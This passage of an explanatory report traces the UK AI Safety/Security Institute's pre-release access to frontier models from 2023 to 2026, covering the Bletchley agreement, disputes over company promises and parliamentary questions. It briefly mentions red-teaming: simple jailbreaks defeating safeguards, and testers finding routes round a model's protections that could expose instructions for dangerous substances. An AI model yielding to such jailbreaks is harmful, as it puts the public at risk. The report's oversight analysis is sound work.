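Paul Christiano, a co-founder of ARC, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board while ARC's evaluation team was a Taskforce partner. Ministers told Parliament in September that the board would "guide and shape" the Taskforce's work, and in the same statement they praised the partnerships and identified Christiano as an ARC researcher (UK Parliament). They did not make clear whether he could advise on the choice of partners, or on how much of the programme should go to the risks that ARC studied.

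The closest thing to an official answer is a general statement in the first report that all appointments would comply with DSIT's "normal" policy on conflicts of interest. Hogarth did not mention ARC there, or say whether Christiano would stand aside from decisions that affected it. There is no evidence that Christiano influenced the choice of ARC Evals, which was an obvious candidate anyway because very few groups had tested a frontier model before release. Still, the Taskforce could easily have stated when he would withdraw from discussions.

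Hogarth had wanted a "neutral third party" to develop the tests, but several partners had worked with AI companies, and Khlaaf and Christiano had both worked at OpenAI. Such experience is hard to get elsewhere, and former employees no longer answer to the company. The greater problem was that evaluators still needed the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and a government contract with an evaluator could not compel the developer to give it.

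## How did the access compare with what later reporting showed?

The government tested some AI models before their release, but access came more slowly than ministers had implied, and it told the public little about the tests. By May 2024 AISI had confirmed one such test. That spring, critics accused OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of breaking a promise, usually meaning the Bletchley testing agreement of 2 November 2023 rather than the June 2023 pledge. In 2026 a minister told Parliament that AISI had tested two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, before their launch.

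### The Bletchley testing agreement

Ten countries and the European Union joined the agreement, but China, which had signed the summit's declaration on AI risks the day before, did not. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the session, also names ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Hogarth and a Commons committee later counted nine, probably because they treated Google and Google DeepMind as one company. Only Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had been part of the June pledge.

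The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They acknowledged that the tests should cover dangerous abilities, especially those that threaten national security or public safety, and should happen both before and after release. They described putting the session's outcomes into practice as a "shared ambition". But no company committed to giving a model to any government, and the participants set no deadline, did not describe what testers could do with a model, and set no penalty for refusing.

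Each government was to ensure that outsiders tested the models "developed within their countries". Eight of the ten companies were American, so a narrow reading would have made Britain responsible mainly for Google DeepMind, which is based in London. But the participants also expected governments to work together, and they did not limit the right of any country where a model is in use to protect its citizens. Britain also announced that AISI's first milestone would be to have its tests ready for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024.

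Ministers made the commitments sound firmer than they were. Sunak called them a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release. In the chair's summary of the whole summit, the UK government wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing", a phrase that does not appear in the statement from the session. The chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic were more careful, and both welcomed the new institute in the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* without mentioning giving it a model. In the same press release, Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

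### One confirmed test

Hogarth (2024) announced in his *third progress report* on 5 February that AISI had "started pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies". He said the tests would cover misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons, effects on society, the ability to act autonomously, and the strength of safeguards. He did not name any model or company, or describe the access.

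By then the institute was better able to use any access it got. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, was joining as a research director, and the number of partner organisations had doubled to more than 20. But two of the academics Hogarth had recruited in 2023, Krueger and Chowdhury, were leaving or stepping back.

According to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*, Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were pressing the government to test faster and wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found a fault. The Bletchley statement covered neither point. Digital Watch gave Google's Gemini Ultra as an example of the models AISI was testing.

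Hogarth confirmed that AISI had tested one model before release, though earlier statements used the plural. In February he wrote of "models", and the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* credited AISI with the first evaluations by any government of frontier models "before and after release". But in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published in May, Hogarth described the work announced in the Budget as tests on "a frontier model before it was deployed". The Budget's wording could cover one model tested before release and others tested afterwards. Hogarth did not rule out further tests. He wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies and promised to share more later.

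In April, Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had asked the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether AISI had received the models that developers were about to release, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park". He also asked whether companies had changed their models at the institute's request. Donelan replied that the identity of the models was "highly commercially sensitive information" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2024). She said the government expected "relevant action" wherever testers found risks, but did not say whether any had been needed.

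### Did the companies break a promise?

Two days after that exchange, on 19 April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed AISI to test a model before release. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so, according to the summary in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). The Center for AI Safety, which had partnered with the Taskforce, reported in its newsletter that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model on public sale, without giving AISI a chance to test it first. The newsletter also said that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and that others at the companies worried about leaks of trade secrets and delays to launches.

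Press reports said the companies had "yet to" share their models, but later accounts said they had "failed to". The Center for AI Safety wrote that all three companies had failed to share their models. A month later, *Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, similarly said that three of the four major developers had failed to provide access that AISI had requested. Both relied on press reporting, so neither is independent confirmation. The difference in wording matters because a company that had not yet shared its next model could still do so before launching it. Only Anthropic was said to have already released a specific new model untested.

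The Center for AI Safety took the episode as a strong sign that companies would drop safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests. There is a decent case for this, since Sunak had announced the agreement in front of the companies and Hogarth had written that they "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". If either man was wrong, the companies had months to correct him. When reporters asked them in April why they had not shared their models, they talked about practical difficulties and did not deny having agreed.

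Readers of the newsletter asked almost immediately what the companies had agreed to, and nobody could produce a written commitment. One reader suspected that the Bletchley statement was the story's only basis. Another concluded that the companies had probably broken the spirit of an informal understanding, but that it would be wrong to accuse them of breaking specific written commitments. The newsletter's author then rewrote its opening paragraph to set out the evidence more clearly. The companies' silence also has an innocent explanation, since they were still negotiating with the British government and had little to gain from contradicting the Prime Minister.

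The June pledge does not support the accusation, because it was for "early or priority" access. Anthropic could have released Claude 3 untested and still kept its word by giving officials favourable terms on released models. Some critics treated the pledge as a promise of pre-release access. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had made such a promise before the summit, but Microsoft was not part of the June announcement.

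According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Meta instead argued that an American company should have to comply only with American rules. The newsletter objected that the United States had agreed to work with Britain on testing. Meta's argument had more merit than the newsletter allowed, because the Bletchley statement does link each government's role to models developed in its own country. But it was still an odd reply to a request for voluntary help, since no British rule required Meta to give it.

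The reporting may also have been wrong. A commenter on an online forum wrote that people at AISI, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had told them privately that the article was "very wrong" and that DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before release. These people reportedly couldn't say more because information about unreleased models was secret. The claim is anonymous and second-hand, and it can't be checked. It could still be true, because confidentiality, which Donelan had just cited in the Commons, would have stopped AISI from correcting a false report. But a month later Hogarth confirmed only one pre-release test, though he had good reason to publicise any others the companies would let him mention.

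By April 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had probably not given AISI much access to their models before release, and no published promise obliged them to. The clearest failure was the government's, because ministers had described a statement of shared intentions as an agreement to test, and the public reasonably expected tests.

### What MPs asked for, and what they got

On 20 May 2024 AISI published its first detailed results. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, they covered five models, all already available to the public. Hogarth reported that even basic "jailbreaks" could defeat the models' safeguards, but the institute had not needed special access to find this out. He also described Bletchley more mildly than he had in February, writing that the companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations".

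The committee published its report eight days later. Its members said they were "concerned by suggestions" that AISI could not get unreleased models, and that this, "if true", would undermine the institute's mission. They did not find that any company had refused access. They asked the government to name the models AISI had tested before release, describe the tests and summarise the results. They also asked it to say whether developers had made changes, or had declined to make changes that AISI asked for, and to name any company that had refused access and give its reasons. They wrote that a refusal would contravene "the reported agreement" at Bletchley, and the word "reported" suggests that they were not sure what the companies had agreed to either.

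DSIT did not reply when Computer Weekly asked whether it had tested all the models that companies had agreed to provide, according to the article *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. After the July 2024 general election, the new Labour government had to answer the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's questions. The committee published the government's response in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after its own report.

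Ministers did not give MPs the full account they had wanted. They replied that AISI was working with several developers but that many of the details were too commercially sensitive to publish, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary (see Whittaker, *Governance of AI*). They promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, partly to strengthen its role in leading *voluntary* collaboration. Another law firm's summary, Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, adds that work was continuing on "securing access agreements" for testing before and after release. Clifford had told MPs in November 2023 that the first three agreements were being negotiated. Fourteen months later, the government was still negotiating with at least one developer, though it may have signed some agreements in the meantime.

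### Access from late 2024 to 2026

By November 2024, at least some of the companies that Politico had listed as holding back had worked with AISI on testing. That month, in *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung reported that AISI had evaluated 16 models. They named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it to test their most advanced systems. Meta was not on their list, which they did not present as complete. They did not say how many of the 16 models AISI had tested before release. In a separate account from before it was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, AISI reported "several" pre-deployment tests.

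One of the models was OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem in steps before answering. According to the online reference site Longterm Wiki, the British and American institutes tested o1 together before its release, comparing its abilities in cybersecurity, biology and software development with those of other models. OpenAI had therefore given the British government an unreleased model, whatever its position had been in April.

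By October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That month Anthropic and OpenAI described letting British and American government testers attack their safeguards to find weaknesses. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, describes AISI's earlier update on this work as highlighting "developer-provided deep system access". When Hogarth used "deep" in September 2023, the access was only promised. Two years later companies had provided it, and they had a reason to, because the government's testers were helping them fix their products.

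Ministers remained reluctant to name models. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. The technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests or receives (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Donelan, a minister from the other party, had given the same answer in 2024.

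Five months later another minister gave more detail, saying at the start of the Lords debate of 16 June that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" to have had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A peer described Fable as "Mythos with guardrails". If that is right, the institute could compare a more and a less protected version of much the same model before either was public. That is considerably more access than officials had in November 2023.

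But early access gave the institute no power over the release. Another peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards before launch, including weaknesses that might let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The peer wanted a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister replied that AISI had tested the models and that the government had advised companies on protecting themselves, but did not offer the power. Chi Onwurah, the new chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in a September 2026 letter whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

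AISI has also had access to "helpful-only" versions of OpenAI's models, according to the company's 2025 account of their work together. The table compares this later access with what officials described in autumn 2023.

| Kind of access | Autumn 2023 | 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | In use, reportedly on "logging-free" terms | In regular use, with some results published |
| Unreleased models | Collaboration on testing agreed in principle | One test confirmed by May 2024; later o1, Mythos and Fable |
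| Safeguards off | Not mentioned | "Helpful-only" versions of OpenAI models by 2025 |
| Fine-tuning | Wanted by Hogarth; no agreement announced | Unclear |
| Weights and activations | Not requested "at this stage" | Unclear |

The companies have given evaluators much of what Hogarth called deep access. They have done much less, at least in public, to support the fine-tuning and interpretability research he planned. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had interviewed dozens of people working on evaluations, found that testers with access could usually only send prompts through an API. They could not examine the training data, which might have shown them what dangerous knowledge a model had absorbed.

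The AI Security Institute (AISI) has clearly gained better access since then, but it describes that access in general terms, as "pre-deployment access to leading AI models" and "privileged access" to the companies' "development approaches". The second phrase could mean anything from regular conversations with a company's engineers to detailed records of how it trained a model. It is not evidence that AISI can fine-tune the companies' closed models or inspect their weights.
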